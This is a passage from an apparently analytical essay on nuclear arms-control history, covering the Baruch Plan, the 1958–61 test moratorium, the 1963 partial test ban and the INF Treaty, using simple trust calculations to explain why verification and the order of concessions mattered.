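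In the first detailed Soviet denunciation of the plan, the party newspaper *Pravda* attacked the timetable, asking why America could go on making bombs throughout most of the process. *Pravda* had read the terms correctly. Acheson's committee had written that neither proposing the plan nor starting the authority's work required the United States to stop making bombs, and that the U.S. government would decide when to stop in light of the world situation.

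The formula for required trust shows how much the order matters. Suppose both sides want control to succeed, with the stag-hunt values C = 4, T = 3 and R = 2. Under Baruch's order, the United States would lose little if the Soviet Union left early, so let the American S be 1.5. Its required trust is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3. The Soviet Union would have shown its mines and laboratories to a country with atomic bombs, so let the Soviet S be −6, which makes its required trust 8/9. These values are only illustrative, but with them the United States could go ahead even if it thought the Soviet Union would probably cheat, while Soviet leaders would have to be almost 90 per cent sure of American good faith. Gromyko's order would roughly swap the two figures, because the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone had looked for a hidden Soviet programme.

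The survey could also change what the Americans wanted, because a list of Soviet sites makes a strike, or a race against a rival whose weaknesses are known, more attractive. T then rises, and if it rises above C, the commitment problem returns.

The two sides could have paired their concessions, for example by halting American bomb production on the day the survey began. This would have answered the criticism in *Pravda*, but American forces had shrunk after the war and could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion, and officials counted on the bomb to make up the difference. A halt would also have been easier to reverse than the survey, because a country could reopen its factories but could not hide mines it had already revealed. The two governments would have had to agree how many months without new bombs were a fair exchange for a map of the mines.

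### What the United States put at risk

The first American risk that Zaidi and Dafoe list is lost leverage. Some officials thought the bomb, which they called "the winning weapon", gave the United States coercive power in every other dispute, and that merely holding talks would weaken that power. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks Truman threw away a bargaining advantage when he committed the country to international control in late 1945. But Secretary of State Byrnes had turned to international control because the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union, so the leverage at risk may have been small.

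The talks could also expose two secrets that the Americans had good reason to keep. Groves was trying to corner the world's uranium through an agency called the Combined Development Trust, and in December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97 per cent of world output. An authority that started with raw materials would have uncovered this effort almost at once. The other secret was how few bombs the Americans had. In January 1946 military planners based a war plan on having 196, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal gave him the figure in 1947. Stalin would have learned from an honest count that the American monopoly was much weaker than it looked.

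Any technical information that leaked would have reached a Soviet programme able to use it. Stalin had decided to copy the American method, and in 1946 his engineers were struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale. They were already learning from what the Americans had published. The Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project released in August 1945, had a Russian print run of 30,000. The report's first edition mentioned the unexpected poisoning of the reactors at Hanford. Groves removed the mention from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the deletion.

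This example also shows that a government can reveal useful knowledge without cooperating with anyone. Groves had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to set the limit of what people could discuss in public. Soviet scientists already had information from print and from spies, so disclosures at the UN might have saved them less than the year the Acheson committee estimated. The Americans also feared that negotiations would slow their own programme, but both the American and Soviet programmes continued unhindered during the talks.

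The remaining risks were political. The talks could disappoint voters if they failed. They might also make people more aware of what atomic bombs did to cities, making it harder for the government to rouse them for a war. Support was fragile too. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned public opinion towards military control of atomic energy at home, and Truman went along with this shift. The fight over the domestic law coincided with the diplomacy, split opinion along similar party lines and used up much of the energy of the scientists campaigning for international control.

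Individual officials could lose standing too. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, made his strongest case for cooperation in September 1945, just before he retired, when it could do little harm to his career. They suggest people who want ambitious agreements should look for allies among officials about to leave office.

Stalin had much less to fear from public opinion. A week after Baruch's speech, the American ambassador in Moscow reported that Soviet newspapers had printed most of Gromyko's answer but had not yet described Baruch's proposal (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

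### What the Soviet Union put at risk

The gravest danger for the Soviet Union was that inspectors would find its mines and plants and make it possible to attack them. Wallace raised this with Truman in July 1946. The fear was reasonable, since the American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force between 1945 and 1949 to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed bombing Soviet atomic facilities if Moscow did not accept the Baruch Plan.

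Secrecy was an important part of the Soviet defence. In the late 1940s American planners had immense difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about the country. Zaidi and Dafoe think better intelligence about Soviet atomic sites could have helped make a preventive strike realistic. Baruch's survey would have supplied some of that intelligence. Other obstacles would have remained, since the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and its public did not want another war. But a Soviet planner in 1946 did not know how many bombs the United States had, and could not count on either obstacle lasting.

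Stalin opposed foreign inspection or monitoring missions on Soviet territory. The presence of outsiders could also have weakened his government's hold at home, and a promise not to attack would not have removed this danger.

Soviet officials also expected the authority to serve American interests. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, thought that any controlling organisation would in practice probably be American. The Commission's membership was evidence for his view. According to the ambassador's telegram, the delegates of Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico announced on the day Gromyko spoke that their governments approved of Baruch's proposals. With the United States, that made seven of the Commission's twelve members. The authority was to own the Soviet Union's uranium, decide where new plants would go and license its power stations. A government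 that expected to lose every vote had reason to worry about such a body even if the United States kept all its promises.

### The dispute over the veto

Each permanent member of the Security Council can veto its decisions. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters so that a violator could not use it to escape punishment. Gromyko insisted on keeping it, and the early talks centred on this dispute.

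Acheson, the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann and Wallace all thought that Baruch was wrong to focus on the veto. If the Soviet Union seized the authority's plants on its territory and began to make bombs, only the threat of war would be strong enough to stop it. The other countries could make that threat despite a Soviet veto, and abolishing the veto would not make them any more willing to fight. A breach by a great power would also wreck cooperation throughout the UN, leaving no working council to apply the new rule. In September 1946 Wallace said publicly that once a treaty was in force, the veto question "becomes meaningless", because the remaining signatories could respond to a violation however they chose.

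This argument is convincing for a violation by one of the two main rivals, the case that mattered most. It is weaker for violations by smaller countries, because a great power could have used its veto to shelter an ally that cheated. The veto also mattered more to the Soviet Union than the critics' reasoning implies. Without the veto, a majority friendly to the United States could have given it legal authority to impose sanctions, or worse, on a disputed charge, even though the Soviet Union would have been no easier to defeat in a war. Baruch was therefore demanding a concession that would have put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage while adding little to American security.

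Baruch then found it hard to back down on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may have been trapped by his own rhetoric, having told the public and the political elite that everything depended on it. He gave less attention to the order of the stages, which determined how exposed each side would be.

### Whether suspicion killed the plan

On 30 December 1946 ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant that the plan could go no further. Talks continued until 1949 without result.

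The Baruch Plan negotiations were a stag hunt that failed for lack of trust only if both governments preferred mutual restraint to every other outcome, and there is evidence that neither did. Trust was certainly falling. The two governments had quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Truman's cancellation of wartime aid may have hardened Soviet attitudes. The discovery of Soviet spies also damaged trust, though historians disagree about how far it changed American policy.

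Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway examined cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the last months of 1946. They show the Soviet government working hard on its public position. Skobel'tsyn had warned in October that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for the same reason, and he suggested adding a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved the addition two days later. Holloway concludes that the two men followed the talks carefully, but that this does not mean they thought agreement possible or even desirable.

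The Soviet bomb programme alone does not show that Stalin opposed mutual restraint, because a leader who wanted it but expected the Americans to keep their bombs would also have started a programme. Gromyko's later testimony can be read both ways. Forty years afterwards, he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his. The first statement suggests that Stalin wanted the weapon whatever the Americans did, and the second that he saw no prospect of their disarming.

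Other evidence makes the first reading more likely. According to the historians Zaidi and Dafoe draw on, Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or compensate with larger conventional forces. To him, "scientific exchange" meant extracting secrets from the Americans. He valued the payoffs R (the race) and T highly, and it is hard to find a version of C that he would have preferred.

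Baruch and his team believed their plan already contained every concession the United States could safely make. Historians largely conclude that this is why the team did not try harder for a deal. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he could silence doubters by pointing out that they had not seen his secret information. If he had been right, the race would have been comfortable for the Americans, with R close to or above C.

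He was wrong by about sixteen years. The United States therefore erred less by misjudging Soviet intentions than by overestimating what it would get if the talks failed. Better information about Soviet science and uranium might have made Baruch more willing to compromise, but it might also have strengthened the case for attacking before the monopoly ended.

Historians disagree more about the sincerity of Baruch's plan than of Gromyko's. Shane Maddock raises the possibility that Baruch designed his as an obvious propaganda ploy, while others see a cautious man who tried to protect his country in case the deal failed. Historians believe the Soviet Union offered Gromyko's plan for propaganda, without expecting the Americans to accept it, and perhaps to learn more about their programme. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, put some of the blame for the failure on American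 diplomacy, which relied too heavily on a technical scheme and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Oppenheimer, who had helped design the scheme, wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but that Americans still had to ask why they had failed. He faulted his government for leaving the matter to UN forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders at the highest level.

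Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. That seems right, because the order of concessions would probably have deterred even a Soviet leader who wanted international control of atomic weapons, and Stalin would probably have rejected a fair order too. The record does not support the idea that two willing governments missed an agreement through misunderstanding.

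### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. Oppenheimer had reached a similar conclusion by April 1947, when he wrote in a letter that control would either profoundly alter relations between the powers or be impossible (quoted by Ozga, 2001, in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*). Later that year he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

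The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. They would have had to accept a junior place in the world. That would have made a bomb of their own less valuable and an American-led authority easier to tolerate, but they would still have had to reveal their sites first.

Fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia would also have helped. If the Soviet Union had wanted less territory and influence, or the United States had objected less, each would have had less reason to expect a betrayal and less to lose from one. But the two governments would have had to settle most of their other disputes before the atomic one.

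Leaders might also have been more afraid of the race. Most American officials looked no more than about ten years ahead and expected to stay in front for that long. By 1959 the nuclear powers had more than 10,000 bombs. A government that had foreseen this in 1946 would have put a much lower value on R and might have accepted more risk to avoid the race. Both sides would have needed to share this fear, however, because the United States would only have had a weaker bargaining position if Stalin had been unworried.

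Zaidi and Dafoe's list also includes a successful American strike on the Soviet programme, or threats strong enough to stop it. Either would have achieved control by leaving the Soviet Union no choice. Forcing control in this way would have needed more bombs and better targets than the Americans had, and it would probably have started a general war in which Soviet troops occupied much of Europe.

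The last of the five counterfactuals is parity in both conventional and nuclear forces. It bears most directly on the order of concessions, because two equally armed countries can give up the same things at the same time. Neither has to reveal where its mines are in return for a promise about the other's bombs. In 1946, nuclear parity was possible only if the United States disarmed first or the Soviet Union built the bomb.

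## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 and the missile treaty of 1987

By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, so both would give up much the same by halting nuclear tests, which had not been true of the atomic proposals of 1946. Neither had to hand over bombs or reveal its uranium mines, and either could resume testing if the other did. The moratorium they began that year had no inspections and lasted less than three years, while the missile treaty they signed in 1987, which let each side station inspectors at the other's factory gates, lasted more than thirty.

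### A halt made of separate promises

The National Security Archive (2003), which publishes declassified documents, counts 231 nuclear weapons exploded in the atmosphere by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Fallout frightened people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests unilaterally, which put pressure on the United States and Britain to follow.

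President Eisenhower first wanted scientists to determine whether cheating could be detected. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer. On 22 August, the day after they finished, he offered to stop testing for one year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open. In November, Eisenhower (1958) reminded the public in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the offer held "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union".

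He had to remind them because Soviet tests had resumed on 20 September and continued until 3 November. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had accepted the date for the talks but not the moratorium. John Foster, a former head of an American weapons laboratory, made this point in his foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), an official history by a scientist who had helped run the American tests. After 3 November both sides stopped testing, but they signed no agreement.

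The two governments then made different promises. On 28 August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, according to *Atom Tests*, a New Zealand Press Association report from Moscow. Four months later, shortly before his own commitment expired, Eisenhower (1959) declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was "free to resume" testing. He promised only to announce any resumption in advance, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

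By 1961, the Soviet Union had promised not to be the first to resume testing, while the United States had promised only to give notice before it resumed. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union had not specified whether a French test counted as a Western one under its pledge.

### The Soviet series of September 1961

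The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again. An *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian records that American intelligence had picked up the news beforehand and officials were already drafting a reply. The warning was of little use, because the first bomb went off 49 hours after Muscovites heard the announcement on the radio, according to Time's *Russia*.

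Forty-four more explosions followed within 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT). American estimates of the largest ranged from 58 to 63 megatons, though the usual figure today is about 50.

Nobody could have prepared such a test series in two days. The British Foreign Office reasoned, in a statement reported in a newspaper archived at Papers Past, that the Russians must have been preparing while they were still discussing a ban at Geneva. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision to resume testing at a Kremlin meeting in July, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Andrei Sakharov, a leading bomb designer, was the only person there who openly objected. He argued that new tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security.

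The July meeting shows that the decision came at least a month before the announcement. President Kennedy later said that preparations had gone on "for many months", which is likely given the size of the series. The evidence for secret explosions before September is much weaker. A week after the announcement, CIA analysts wrote only that if the Soviet Union had tested secretly, some of the new tests would use what it had learned (CIA, 1961).

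Preparing to test did not break anyone's promise, and the Americans were doing some of it themselves. On 7 August 1961 Kennedy approved raising the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton, and the next day his national security adviser asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, for a standby test plan. The State Department's Office of the Historian lists both documents in *August 1961*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had been pressing for new tests since Kennedy took office. The Soviet preparations differed in that they were nearly complete before anyone outside noticed.

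### The reasons Moscow gave

On 9 September Khrushchev blamed the dispute over Berlin, saying that he had resumed testing only because the West was threatening war over his proposal for a German peace treaty, according to Realtime1960s' news digest *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. The CIA also thought that Berlin had almost certainly played a major part in the timing. Khrushchev had hoped to win concessions there by threatening to act alone, but the West responded with new military preparations. The White House (1961) called the announcement that testing would resume "atomic blackmail".

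Soviet officials also pointed to the French tests, arguing that a member of NATO was improving the West's weapons while its allies refrained from testing. Four French explosions hardly explain a Soviet series of 45, but they let Moscow claim that the West had already broken the condition in the Soviet pledge. Eisenhower's statement was a better reason for preparing to test, since Soviet planners had to assume from it that American tests could restart at any time. But the United States had not restarted, so the statement could not justify resuming first.

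Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, offered another explanation when talks reopened in November. He said the United States was ahead in weapons development and his country could not let it keep that advantage. This reason is the hardest to dismiss, because a freeze favors whichever side is ahead when it starts. Kennedy later published figures that allow a rough check. Before September 1961, the United States had conducted 20 tests of a megaton or more and the Soviet Union 16. Afterwards the Soviet Union led by 30 to 20.

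### How long America took to answer

The United States had let its testing organisation decay. According to Ogle, the military task force that ran tests in the Pacific weakened from early 1959 and disappeared in 1961. In late 1959 planners worked towards being able to test in Nevada at 90 days' notice, but by mid-1960 work there had shifted from readiness to research on detecting tests. Foster called the eventual return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly".

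On 5 September 1961, Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume, and a small device exploded beneath Nevada in the middle of the month, two weeks after the first Soviet test. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. These tests were needed for the largest bombs and for studying the effects of high-altitude explosions.

Unreadiness explains only part of those eight months. Kennedy did not order preparations for atmospheric tests until early November, and he then spent the winter deciding whether to carry them out. He wanted to avoid a mushroom cloud over American soil, so he asked Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, to let the United States test at Christmas Island in the Pacific. Macmillan did not think the West had to match the Soviet tests, and he insisted on tying any Western tests to a new disarmament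 offer. The State Department's Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which covers the arms control papers of 1961 to 1963, describes these exchanges.

The delay does not seem to have put the country in danger. In his televised address of 2 March 1962, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet tests had not in themselves given Moscow nuclear superiority. They had given its laboratories enough data to work on for two or three years, and he feared the next series if America stood still. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, did not think that even giving up atmospheric tests altogether would endanger American security at that time. The United States already had a large arsenal, and turning a successful test into a deployed weapon takes years, so the country had time to respond to a surprise.

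### Readiness to resume as a protection

Kennedy resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had taken the same position in a letter of October 1961 (State Department, Office of the Historian, *October 1961*). At the United Nations that autumn, India proposed a new ban without inspection, and the United States rejected it.

The obvious alternative was to try another pause but stay ready to test throughout. If its rival cheats, a side that has stayed ready loses weeks instead of months, so it can accept a pause with less trust. Readiness should also make the rival less eager to cheat, since any lead would be brief.

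Kennedy said that his government had thoroughly explored staying ready to test during a moratorium and found it impossible. In a free society, he argued, top scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not stay alert for years in case another country broke its word. An authoritarian government could order its scientists to wait, so an uninspected pause would burden a free society more, even if both sides were equally sincere.

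Readiness also has a drawback that Kennedy did not mention. Outsiders cannot tell whether a country is keeping a test site ready to guard against betrayal or to carry one out. If both sides keep their crews and devices prepared, either can resume testing faster, and each has more reason to fear that the other is about to.

He soon had to attempt what he had called impossible, because the Joint Chiefs agreed to support a partial test ban in 1963 only on certain conditions. One of these, known as Safeguard C, was that the country stay ready to test in the places where the treaty forbade it. The government commissioned Ogle's history as background for the people responsible for that readiness. In 1985, after two decades of Safeguard C, Foster concluded that underground testing maintained only a small fraction of what the country would need to resume testing in the atmosphere.

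### What an earthquake looks like

After 1961 the Americans wanted inspection, and the argument narrowed to underground tests. Seismographs record earthquakes as well as explosions. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every station is a push. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes the ground towards some stations and pulls it away from others. A clear pull therefore rules out an explosion. If the event is weak or distant, background noise can hide the first movement, and the record then fits either cause.

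The Geneva experts of 1958 had proposed a network of 170 control posts, which they thought would detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But they had judged its performance underground largely from a single American explosion, according to *Record of Cabinet Meeting by Starbird*, an official's notes from December 1959. Several more underground tests in October 1958 suggested that the network would do worse than the experts had believed. The American delegation presented the new data in Geneva in good faith, but Soviet scientists saw them as an excuse and refused to accept them. The National Security Archive notes that the American reading of the data later turned out to be wrong.

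American critics of a ban also worked out how a country might cheat by muffling an underground test. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong shock. If the same bomb hangs in the middle of a large cavern, the hot gas spreads out first and presses on the walls more gently, so they flex and spring back. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 300, making a five-kiloton test look like a blast of about 17 tons. A later American experiment in a salt cavity reduced the signal by a factor of about 70.

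Muffling a test requires a cavern whose volume grows in proportion to the size of the bomb, and the cheating country has to dig it and dispose of the rock without anyone noticing. Muffling is therefore most plausible for small tests, and a country that already had hydrogen bombs had least to gain from those.

### Three inspections or eight

Only a visit to the site could settle whether an unidentified seismic event was a nuclear test. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, called a limited number of such visits the most important part of any control system. At the start of the 1960s, the United States usually proposed 20 visits a year, meant to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year.

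Suppose there were exactly 100, a cheat hid five tests among them, and inspectors chose sites at random. The table gives the chance that the inspectors would visit at least one of the five.

| Inspections a year | Whose figure | Chance of visiting at least one of five hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | American position around 1960 | 68% |
| 10 | Upper American figure, late 1962 | 42% |
| 5 | Lowest number Kennedy would consider | 23% |
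| 3 | Highest usual Soviet figure | 14% |

Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, which would have raised their odds of catching a test, but they might also have found nothing at a site where one had taken place. Officials who treated eight to ten visits as enough were counting on deterrence. The risk of exposure can deter a government even when exposure isn't certain, especially if it could hide only small tests.

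The Soviet Union also changed the number of inspections it would accept. Khrushchev often said that three a year were sufficient. In late 1961 his negotiators withdrew that offer and said that each country's own instruments would be enough. A year later he would again accept two or three inspections, along with a few sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", on Soviet soil. Kennedy answered that two or three boxes were far too few, and Wiesner advised him that the boxes could not replace inspections because scientists knew so little about Soviet earthquakes.

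A misunderstanding then made agreement harder. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote that he accepted an American offer of two to four inspections, which he believed the negotiator Arthur Dean had made in private talks with a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. He had added that only two of these need be in areas without earthquakes, and no interpreter had been present, so that remark may have been the source of the smaller figure. Khrushchev thought that he had met the American demand and that Washington had then raised it. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year. The United States publicly lowered its demand to seven, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work.

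Each government had reasons to read the other's number as a sign of bad faith, which made even a gap of two or three visits hard to close. To many Americans, three visits looked like the choice of a government that meant to cheat. Conservative Republicans in the Senate, whose votes a treaty would need, wanted an ironclad system.

Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. He was partly right about the motive. Apart from its use in telling earthquakes from nuclear tests, Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev also wanted to hide how small his arsenal was, as Truman had in 1946. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

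That admission suggests that the number of inspections was never the main obstacle. If inspectors would reveal Soviet weakness in ten visits, they might well reveal it in two. When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three visits, and hopes of a complete ban ended that day.

### The partial ban of 1963

The negotiators then turned to a draft that avoided the dispute. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but still allowed them underground. Explosions in the three banned environments scatter radioactive debris or give off other signals that a country can detect from outside the other's borders with its own aircraft and instruments. The ban therefore did not require inspectors to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes.

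Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, after less than two weeks of talks on its text. The Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions in return for a clause allowing countries to withdraw. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had argued inside the government that having no treaty was riskier than having one. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

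The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended most fallout from the superpowers' tests but did little to slow their arms race. Underground explosions became routine, and some leaked radioactive gas across borders, a possible breach of the treaty. The National Security Archive (2013) found that Washington and Moscow largely avoided criticizing each other publicly over these leaks. France and China refused to sign and went on to test in the open air. The ban was easy to verify because it still allowed underground tests, which were hard to monitor and which the laboratories most wanted to continue.

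### Letting the inspectors in

By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles in Europe that could reach their targets in minutes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned both countries from having any ground-launched ballistic or cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional.

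Under the 1987 treaty, each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and of the places where it built, stored and deployed them. Inspectors then went to the listed sites to count, returned to watch the destruction, and returned again to check that closed bases had stayed closed. For these last checks, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the final five. In the earlier test-ban talks, Khrushchev had refused to accept more than three inspections a year.

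The treaty also put resident inspectors at a factory on each side. Americans lived at Votkinsk in the Urals, where the Soviet Union assembled its SS-20, the most important of the banned missiles. Soviet inspectors lived at Magna in Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Both teams stayed at the gates and examined vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, so they learned what came out of the factory but little about how people worked inside.

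Votkinsk was hard to monitor because it still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and an SS-25 in its canister looked like a banned SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, and the plutonium in warheads gives off neutrons that pass through canister walls. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the detector that experts developed to tell the two missiles apart by their neutron signatures. It let inspectors identify the missile without opening a warhead.

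By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed all 2,692 of their banned missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. As with uranium mines under the plan of 1946, a total ban made verification easier, because finding a single banned missile was enough to prove a violation.

### Why the Soviet answer changed

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, think part of the explanation is that Soviet leaders changed their minds in the mid-1980s about what they needed to hide. Earlier leaders had feared military spying, and feared that openness would make people at home doubt the system. Satellites had also been photographing both countries for years, so a visit to a missile base revealed less than it would have in 1962.

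Trust between the two governments had improved but was still limited. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to keep an agreement. Vaynman opens *Enemies in Agreement* with this scene and argues that the doubts probably made the treaty possible. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. If political change on the other side brings that estimate closer to 50 per cent, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with monitoring strong enough to limit the damage if the rival does cheat.

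The formula for required trust gives the same result. Suppose inspection would expose cheating early, so that the victim loses less and the cheat gains less. In the stag hunt, let S rise from 0 to 1.5 and T fall from 3 to 2.5. Required trust then drops from 2/3 to 1/4, so a government that thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply can sign. These values are illustrative, but they show how strict inspection can make up for a lack of trust on both sides.

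The Americans also worried about openness. They had called for short-notice inspections almost anywhere, but retreated when Moscow showed signs of agreeing, because the same rule would have opened American sites to Soviet inspectors. In 1988, while the government was considering its next treaty, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections they demanded against the effect on American security.

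Earlier Soviet cheating did not prevent the 1987 treaty. The Soviet Union had built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defence, and the violation was still unresolved when Reagan and Gorbachev signed.

### What either side could have gained by cheating

The Soviet Union would have gained very little from a hidden stock of SS-20s. It already had thousands of warheads on long-range missiles, including the permitted SS-25, that could hit the same European cities. It could not have test-fired the hidden missiles without a serious risk of detection, and their crews could not have trained in the open. The United States would have gained just as little from a few secret Pershings. The payoff from cheating (T) was therefore barely above the payoff from mutual restraint (C), if at all, and the payoff to a betrayed side (S) was tolerable because that side kept the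 forces that deterred an attack.

Breaking the test moratorium offered a larger gain than breaking the missile treaty. New weapon designs could matter for a decade, and the side that kept to the moratorium was left months behind in atmospheric testing. The moratorium also had no inspection. Cheating on the missile treaty offered a small gain and carried a good chance of being caught, so the treaty's long survival does not prove that inspection would work as well when successful cheating could win a decisive advantage.

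### The alleged violation and the end of the treaty

The treaty had no end date, but its inspections ended in 2001. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) explain in *Securing Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* that both sides had three years to destroy their missiles and that verification was to continue for another ten. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

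According to American officials, Russia had flown the missile to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some tests, and to short range from a mobile one. They said the two kinds of test together let Russia develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range. Russia denied this and gave the range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit. It accused the United States in turn, mainly of placing missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland that could also fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected this charge. It released little of the intelligence behind its own accusation, so outsiders had to take much of it on trust, although the NATO allies endorsed the American finding.

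Koch and colleagues conclude that ten more years of verification had seemed like enough but were too few. Extending the inspections to 2014 might not have helped much, because inspectors with the same rights could still have missed the new missile, the 9M729. The resident American inspectors had monitored Votkinsk, but a different firm, in Yekaterinburg, designed the 9M729. The short-notice inspections covered sites the two sides had declared in connection with the old missiles.

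Russia's gain seems to have been modest, since the treaty had always allowed cruise missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, though launchers on land are cheaper and can be hidden in forests. The United States took five years to respond, leaving the treaty on 2 August 2019. It also had China in mind, since a halt between two rivals becomes less valuable to both as a third one arms. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kinds the United States had given up.

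On 18 August 2019, 16 days after leaving the treaty, the United States flew a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres. It had begun research on such weapons in 2017, which the treaty permitted as long as neither side tested or produced one. This research gave the country a readiness it had lacked in 1961, although a missile still needs much more work after an early test flight before it can be deployed. American launchers reached the Philippines in 2024. That November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it ended its self-declared moratorium on deploying such weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

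### Nuclear testing in late 2026

The partial ban of 1963 is still in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would also forbid underground explosions, opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because it needs ratification by 44 named countries. The United States signed but did not ratify it, and Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. Restraint in underground testing therefore depends mostly on separate national decisions, much as all testing restraint did in 1961, though it has lasted far longer this time. From 1999 to the end of 2025, only North Korea openly exploded a nuclear device, most recently in 2017.

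Decisions not to test have become less firm. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary explained days later that these would not involve nuclear explosions, but President Putin had his officials draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear test in 2020 and muffling it to avoid detection. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's worldwide monitoring network said it had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. Its seismographs are far better than those of 1958, but the dispute is again about very small explosions, and the on-site inspections that might settle it cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

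## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

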